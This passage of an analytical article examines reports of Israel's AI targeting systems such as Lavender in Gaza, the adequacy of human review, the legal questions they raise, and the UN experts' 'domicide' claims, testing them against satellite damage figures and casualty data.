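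| Presence | Sensors may check at the moment of attack | Someone confirms it shortly before the strike | The officer has an alert, perhaps hours old |
| Bystanders | People set any limit beforehand | Planners use a current count for that building | Planners use an estimate from pre-war numbers |

An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds does little more to verify the target's identity and status than an autonomous weapon would, and may be worse at confirming that the target is present. A weapon with a working sensor would at least examine the house when it attacked, whereas the air force bombed one house seven hours after the target was last known to be home.

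The military would say that the 20 seconds were only one step in a long process. This is its best reply, and it is somewhat convincing as far as bystanders are concerned. The Jerusalem Post reported that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles after launch because civilians appeared near the target, which is plainly a human decision.

In the first two of the official's seven stages, intelligence staff decide whether a man is a militant. Later stages deal with how to strike him, whether the plan is lawful, how many others may die and whether he is still there. A lawyer or commander could ask for the evidence of his membership, but nothing in the official's description requires them to investigate it again. If intelligence staff failed to notice that the man was a civil defence worker, a strike could still kill him even if every later stage worked as intended.

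The army may also have loosened its standard for who counted as a target. The drone operator in the Haaretz investigation said the army had widened its targeting to people it considered linked to Hamas now or in the past. A careful analyst could confirm a past link and still approve an attack on a man who was no longer a fighter.

Discussing the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, the military told The Jerusalem Post that more mistakes can happen in such operations because people have less time to understand the whole battlefield. Soldiers carrying out a rescue under fire can't choose to take more time, but an officer reviewing a list of junior suspects is short of time mainly because the army wants more targets.

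### Does using Lavender break the law?

The military's legal case is that its tools help it verify targets. An analyst who can see phone intercepts, aerial images and captured documents together should make fewer mistakes than one who searches for each separately. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the military said that "if anything" the tools had reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. It also argues, correctly, that the law judges a commander on the information available before the strike, not on the results.

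This is sound as an argument about software in general. The law of war does not forbid databases, and an army that ignored a useful one might be taking less care than it could. RUSI accepted that AI could improve targeting but concluded that Israel's use of it in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy. It added that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the systems. The military claims that the systems make targeting more accurate, but it has published no comparison of error rates with and without them.

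International law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak take the opposite view in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. They say everyone whose Lavender score passes a threshold becomes a target. If the army used it that way, their objection is strong, because resembling a fighter is a reason to investigate someone but does not make them a lawful target. Human Rights Watch was more cautious, finding that faulty data and inexact approximations put Israeli forces at risk of violating the law, particularly the rule of distinction.

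The main question is whether a high score was enough to make someone a target without further examination. The military denies that it ever was. Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on +972's reporting, so their legal conclusion can't be more certain than the officers' testimony about what happened after Lavender produced a name.

There is less disagreement about the law than this suggests. The IDF paper states that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. An officer who only listened for a man's voice before approving a strike would have broken the military's own rules, regardless of how international law applies. Abraham's sources said that the army had authorised this practice. If they are right, officers were not following the directives that the military cites.

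A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover decision-support systems, because a person approves the strike. The UN talks on the subject, held in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, similarly treats military AI that is not part of a weapon as a separate field. An army could satisfy a ban on autonomous weapons by adding a 20-second check, unless states also agree on what the person approving a strike has to know.

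## What "domicide" means and whether AI explains the destruction

The experts took the word "domicide" from geography. In *Domicide* (2001), Porteous and Smith used it for the planned destruction of homes, whether to persecute an ethnic group or to build an airport. Geographers have since applied it to both the Syrian civil war and British housing policy, according to *Rethinking domicide*. PIN-UP's *Deconstructing Home* dates the word itself to the late 1800s.

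The term "domicide" can cover both demolishing homes for a bypass and destroying them in a massacre, so it is too broad to be of much use to a prosecutor. Balakrishnan Rajagopal, the housing rapporteur among the five experts, tried to make it more precise. In *The right to adequate housing during violent conflict*, a 2022 report to the UN General Assembly, he proposed adding domicide to the list of acts that can be crimes against humanity. Under his draft definition, someone must deliberately destroy homes, make them uninhabitable or systematically deny people housing in some other way. The conduct must also violate international law and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.

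Destroyed buildings alone therefore don't prove domicide, because an army that flattened a district while fighting lawfully would not have committed it. A besieging army could also commit domicide without damaging any buildings, by cutting off water and heating until everyone left.

*Domicide* (Rajagopal, 2026), a follow-up report on Gaza and three other wars, defines domicide differently in two paragraphs. One definition is the deliberate, widespread and systematic destruction of housing. The other is the "widespread or systematic" destruction of housing and essential infrastructure, and doesn't mention intent or illegality. Read literally, the second definition could cover almost any long urban battle.

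### The crimes that already exist

No international court can convict anyone of domicide, because states have not made it a crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, already contains several offences that overlap with it:

- **Unjustified destruction of property** is a war crime if the destruction is extensive, unlawful and wanton, and military necessity does not justify it.
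- **Attacking civilian objects** is a war crime if the attacker intentionally aims at something that is not a military objective.
- **Persecution** is a crime against humanity. It means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to.
- **Forcible transfer** is a crime against humanity in which the perpetrator's acts have the effect of driving people out.

Courts have punished the destruction of homes before. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German general Alfred Jodl partly for ordering the evacuation of northern Norway and the burning of its houses.

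Rajagopal accepts that prosecutors can already charge domicide as a crime against humanity under other names. He argues that a separate crime would close gaps and make courts take the destruction of housing as seriously as other gross abuses. In an interview with Chalabi in *Killing Birdsong*, he blamed this neglect partly on the privileged backgrounds of many lawyers, for whom a home is "like having air to breathe".

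Existing law leaves a small gap. If an army destroys a town and the residents stay in tents among the ruins, forcible transfer may not apply, and persecution requires proof that the army acted because of who the residents were. Prosecutors would have to rely on "other inhumane acts", a residual category. With a crime of domicide, they would not need to rely on that category, but they would still have to prove the hard part, that the army had no lawful military reason to destroy the homes, because the draft definition requires a violation of international law. The objection that existing law suffices seems mostly right for Gaza.

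In March 2024 Rajagopal told the Human Rights Council that his proposal had not "seen adequate response", UN News (2024) reported. A month later he and four colleagues called the destruction of Gaza "a crime against humanity, a domicide", although domicide was still his proposal and only crimes against humanity existed in law.

### A bombed home, a tower and a bulldozed house

Suppose the air force bombs a house to kill a junior militant who is asleep inside with his family. In his 2022 report, Rajagopal allowed two exceptions to the protection of homes: quarters that only combatants use, and civilian housing that has become a military objective through its use. The family's home doesn't fit either exception well. The army would answer that its target is the man, and that the house and the family are collateral damage to be weighed under the rule of proportionality. The draft definition doesn't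 settle whether destruction is "deliberate" when the commander foresees it but doesn't aim for it.

AI target selection could easily be a cause of this kind of destruction. Reportedly, Lavender supplied the names of suspects and "Where's Daddy?" supplied the time to strike. In earlier wars, the army had no practical way to track tens of thousands of junior suspects to their homes.

A power target is different, because the army destroys the building on purpose. If a residential tower has no military use and the army bombs it to frighten the population, the strike is an attack on a civilian object. It is also domicide if it is part of a wider attack on civilians. The Gospel could have proposed the tower, but the army could find a high-rise without software. AI would matter mainly if officers had to document a military reason before bombing and the software made that easy.

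Demolitions by ground troops are also deliberate, and the legal dispute over them is about military necessity. The military says it demolishes buildings to stop Hamas using them or to destroy tunnels, according to Associated Press' *Satellite photos show how Israeli forces have erased Gaza towns* (2026). That could justify blowing up a particular house above a tunnel. It is much harder to accept for Rafah, a city of a quarter of a million people that the army has razed, or for places where it has ploughed away the rubble. Rajagopal cites UN satellite estimates of 95% destruction in one strip of land that the army cleared as a military corridor and 99% in another.

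An officer ordering troops to clear a corridor needs a map but does not need a list of suspects. The demolished towns are therefore the weakest evidence that AI target selection caused domicide, even though they are the best evidence that domicide occurred.

### Damaged homes and destroyed homes

The United Nations statement reported that 60–70% of Gaza's homes, and up to 84% of those in the north, were "either fully destroyed or partly damaged". That wording is accurate, but it groups collapsed houses with houses that need new windows. Palestinian official statistics from two weeks later, cited by the Institute for Palestine Studies, list 79,000 housing units as destroyed and 290,000 as partly damaged. Gaza had about 473,000 units before the war, so roughly 17% had been destroyed.

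The experts also cited damage of $18.5 billion, of which housing made up 72%, or about $13.3 billion. In April 2026, the UN's *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* put physical damage at $35.2 billion. Its figure of $71.4 billion is the cost of recovery and reconstruction over ten years, so it isn't comparable with the $18.5 billion.

The experts' claim that Gaza had lost a larger share of its homes than "any conflict in memory" had destroyed looks sound in comparison with whole countries but doubtful in comparison with single cities. Rajagopal's own 2022 report includes an example of each. The war in Syria had partly or totally destroyed about a third of the country's homes by 2017, while Russia's siege of the Ukrainian city of Mariupol had reportedly damaged or destroyed 90% of apartment buildings. The comparison with Mariupol is relevant because Gaza is not much bigger than a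 large city.

The best series of figures comes from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, whose analysts compare new images with pre-war ones and grade the damage to each structure. The last row is approximate. It adds 9% to the previous count of destroyed structures, because UN News reported a rise of that size since the October 2025 ceasefire.

| Date | Structures destroyed | All structures affected | Source |
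|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2023 | 6,583 | 25,050 | UNOSAT |
| 26 November 2023 | 10,049 | 37,379 | UNOSAT |
| April 2024 | 34,115 | 123,706 | Institute for Palestine Studies |
| 1 December 2024 | 60,368 | 170,812 | UNOSAT |
| 8 July 2025 | 102,067 | 192,812 | UNOSAT |
| 11 October 2025 | 123,464 | 198,273 | UNOSAT |
| 16 June 2026 | about 134,000 | about 200,000 | UN News |

The later totals include structures that were only "possibly damaged", so the column of destroyed structures is safer to compare over time. Israeli data from 2024, reported by Israel National News, showed about 36,000 structures damaged beyond repair, close to UNOSAT's count of destroyed structures at the time. The outlet also pointed out that the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees had claimed over half of Gaza's buildings were completely destroyed, when UNOSAT's figure of 55% included damaged ones.

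The 92% of housing units that Rajagopal and other UN experts cite for October 2025 needs the same care, because it combines destroyed and damaged homes. *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 7 October 2025* (2025), from OCHA, the UN's aid coordination office, lists 160,000 units as destroyed and 276,000 as damaged. That means about a third of Gaza's homes were destroyed and more than half were damaged. UNOSAT's estimate was lower, at 320,622 units damaged or destroyed, partly because UNOSAT (2025) counts every home in a destroyed or severely damaged building, but at most half of those in a moderately damaged building and a fifth of those in a possibly damaged one.

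### What the first six weeks can show

The experts called the more than 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", but they were almost half of all deaths. The total of 33,000 included everyone killed, as Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from fighters.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, gave better evidence of how many of the dead were civilians. It reported that a classified military intelligence database listed 47,653 members of the two main armed groups by name. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. The health ministry's death toll was then 53,000, which would mean that about 83% of the dead were civilians.

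That percentage is an estimate with errors in both directions. The database leaves out fighters the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group, but the ministry's toll probably leaves out many people too. The army's first reply didn't dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them "incorrect" without offering others. Its former chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had claimed in January 2025 that 20,000 militants were dead. Even if he was right, more than 60% of the 53,000 dead were civilians.

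The experts' sentence remains unsupported, because the database figures do not show how many of the first 15,000 dead were fighters. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, yet after 19 months of bombing and ground fighting the army had recorded fewer than 9,000 named militants as dead, so it probably never killed most of the people Lavender marked. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the officers said the army often didn't check who had died in strikes on junior suspects.

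The timing of the reported AI use also fits the deaths better than the destruction. About 45% of the deaths up to April 2024 occurred in the first six weeks, but only 29% of the structures destroyed by then were destroyed in the first seven. Those seven weeks account for about 7.5% of the destruction in the latest satellite count. These figures somewhat understate the early loss of homes, because a tower with 80 apartments counts as one structure. Still, most of the destruction came much later than the period when, according to the experts, the army used AI heavily. For the first two weeks of that period, the army had not yet given officers blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

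### Did AI end a shortage of targets?

*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), published in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2026, makes the most developed argument that AI did cause the destruction. It starts from an exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, Halevi told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings."

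By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that the army's procedures alone could not supply what the government wanted, and that AI filled the gap by producing targets fast enough and making mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

The numbers support part of this. The army struck an average of fewer than 150 targets a day in the 2014 war and about 430 a day in the first 35 days of this one. Even if it still had 5,000 approved targets in reserve after the first 48 hours, it would have needed another 8,500 over the next 33 days, or nearly 260 a day. Its "machine" reportedly produced only 100 a day in 2021. Analysts probably could not have found so many without software. However, ground troops, who entered Gaza on 27 October, would have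 called in some of the strikes, and the army may have counted some places twice.

By the same numbers, the bombing slowed down. The air force struck 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours, or 750 a day, and then about 410 a day as the total rose to 15,000. An existing list of targets explains the fastest bombing of the war. At most, AI kept the campaign from slowing down further when that list ran out.

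Ben Daniel goes too far in claiming that destruction on this scale was impossible without AI. The Second World War destroyed 3.3 million houses in Germany, many of them in Allied bombing raids, and no one used computers to choose the targets. If Netanyahu really didn't care about targets, the air force could have destroyed buildings without identifying targets first.

The point about legal cover is more convincing. If the reported exchange is accurate, Halevi still thought the army needed approved targets, even with the prime minister pressing to bomb buildings. A shortage of targets would then restrain the army, and software that ended the shortage would remove that restraint. The argument would be stronger if it were known how many of the 15,000 targets came from AI, but no figure is public.

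### The other causes

Looser rules on civilian deaths mattered at least as much as AI for the bombing of family homes. A list of 37,000 junior suspects would have led to few strikes on houses if the army had kept its old practice. Without the list, the army would have been willing to bomb such houses under the new rules but would have known of far fewer. Each cause increased the effect of the other, so it makes little sense to attribute the bombing to only one.

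Heavy bombs explain why a strike on one target could destroy so many homes. Choosing targets better would not have protected the neighbours from a bomb that was too large. Rajagopal cites about 6,000 bombs and more than 12,600 destroyed homes between 7 and 12 October 2023, or over two homes per bomb, before Lavender's lists had general approval.

Israel blames Hamas for placing its fighters and infrastructure among civilians. This is a good reason to expect many destroyed homes in any war in Gaza, especially one meant to eliminate Hamas. But Hamas operated from the same crowded cities in 2014, so its tactics alone can't explain why the army struck nearly three times as many targets a day in 2023.

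Demolition on the ground probably explains more of the later destruction than any software does. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the number of destroyed structures rose by about 63,000, while the number with any damage rose by only about 27,000. Most of the newly destroyed buildings had therefore already been damaged. Air strikes destroyed some of them, but Associated Press found that troops had bulldozed or blown up the vast majority of buildings in the roughly 60% of Gaza that Israel holds, and that much of this demolition came after major fighting had ended. Rajagopal also cites reports of remote-controlled vehicles packed with explosives, and of civilian contractors whom the army paid for each structure they knocked down.

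The experts' claim that AI helps explain the toll is plausible for the early deaths if the officers' testimony is right, but AI looks like a minor cause of the loss of homes.

### What UN bodies concluded, and the call for reparations

UN bodies have since gone further than the five experts on the destruction, and have rarely relied on claims about AI. In September 2025 a commission of inquiry set up by the Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide. In May 2026 the UN human rights office condemned "the deliberate and unlawful destruction of wide swathes of Gaza", according to the news report *UN demands Israel prevent 'genocide' in Gaza*. The office's head, Volker Türk, called on Israel to ensure that its military did not commit acts of genocide, which stops short of a finding that it had. The reported findings concern unlawful killings, attacks on civilians and protected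 buildings, and mass displacement, and do not depend on whether software picked the targets.

Israel rejects the accusation of genocide and says it targets Hamas.

Rajagopal's 2026 report repeats the AI claims but adds no new evidence for them. His footnote for the statement that AI systems caused disproportionate civilian harm cites the experts' own April 2024 press release, which relied on +972's reporting. The next footnote cites the Lavender article itself. Both sources rest on the same six officers' accounts, so the report does not independently confirm the claims. Rajagopal asked to visit Israel and the occupied territory, but Israel did not respond.

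Rajagopal's legal conclusions are firmer where AI is not involved. He writes that the reported use of AI "raises serious concerns" under the law of war, but that controlled demolitions after the end of hostilities constitute "wanton destruction". He also writes that the violations "may amount to" war crimes and crimes against humanity and may form part of a genocide. The publicity again went further than the report. A press release from UN experts a few days later, UN (2026), said his analysis had found that the destruction "amounts to war crimes" and had reached the threshold for crimes against humanity and genocide.

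The April 2024 statement also called for a "reparative approach" to rebuilding Gaza, led by Israel and the countries that supported its war. That September, the General Assembly took up part of the idea, affirming Israel's obligation to make reparations for its wrongful acts and calling for an international register of damage. The ceasefire agreement of October 2025 did not address who should pay, and in February 2026 Rajagopal was still urging states to set up registers of damage. In March, the UN experts called the Board of Peace, which the Security Council had endorsed, an "illegal and illegitimate" way to decide Gaza's future, and repeated that responsibility for rebuilding began with Israel.

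By October 2026 large-scale reconstruction had not started. Israel and Hamas had not agreed on how Hamas would disarm, and Israel was keeping most building materials out of Gaza.
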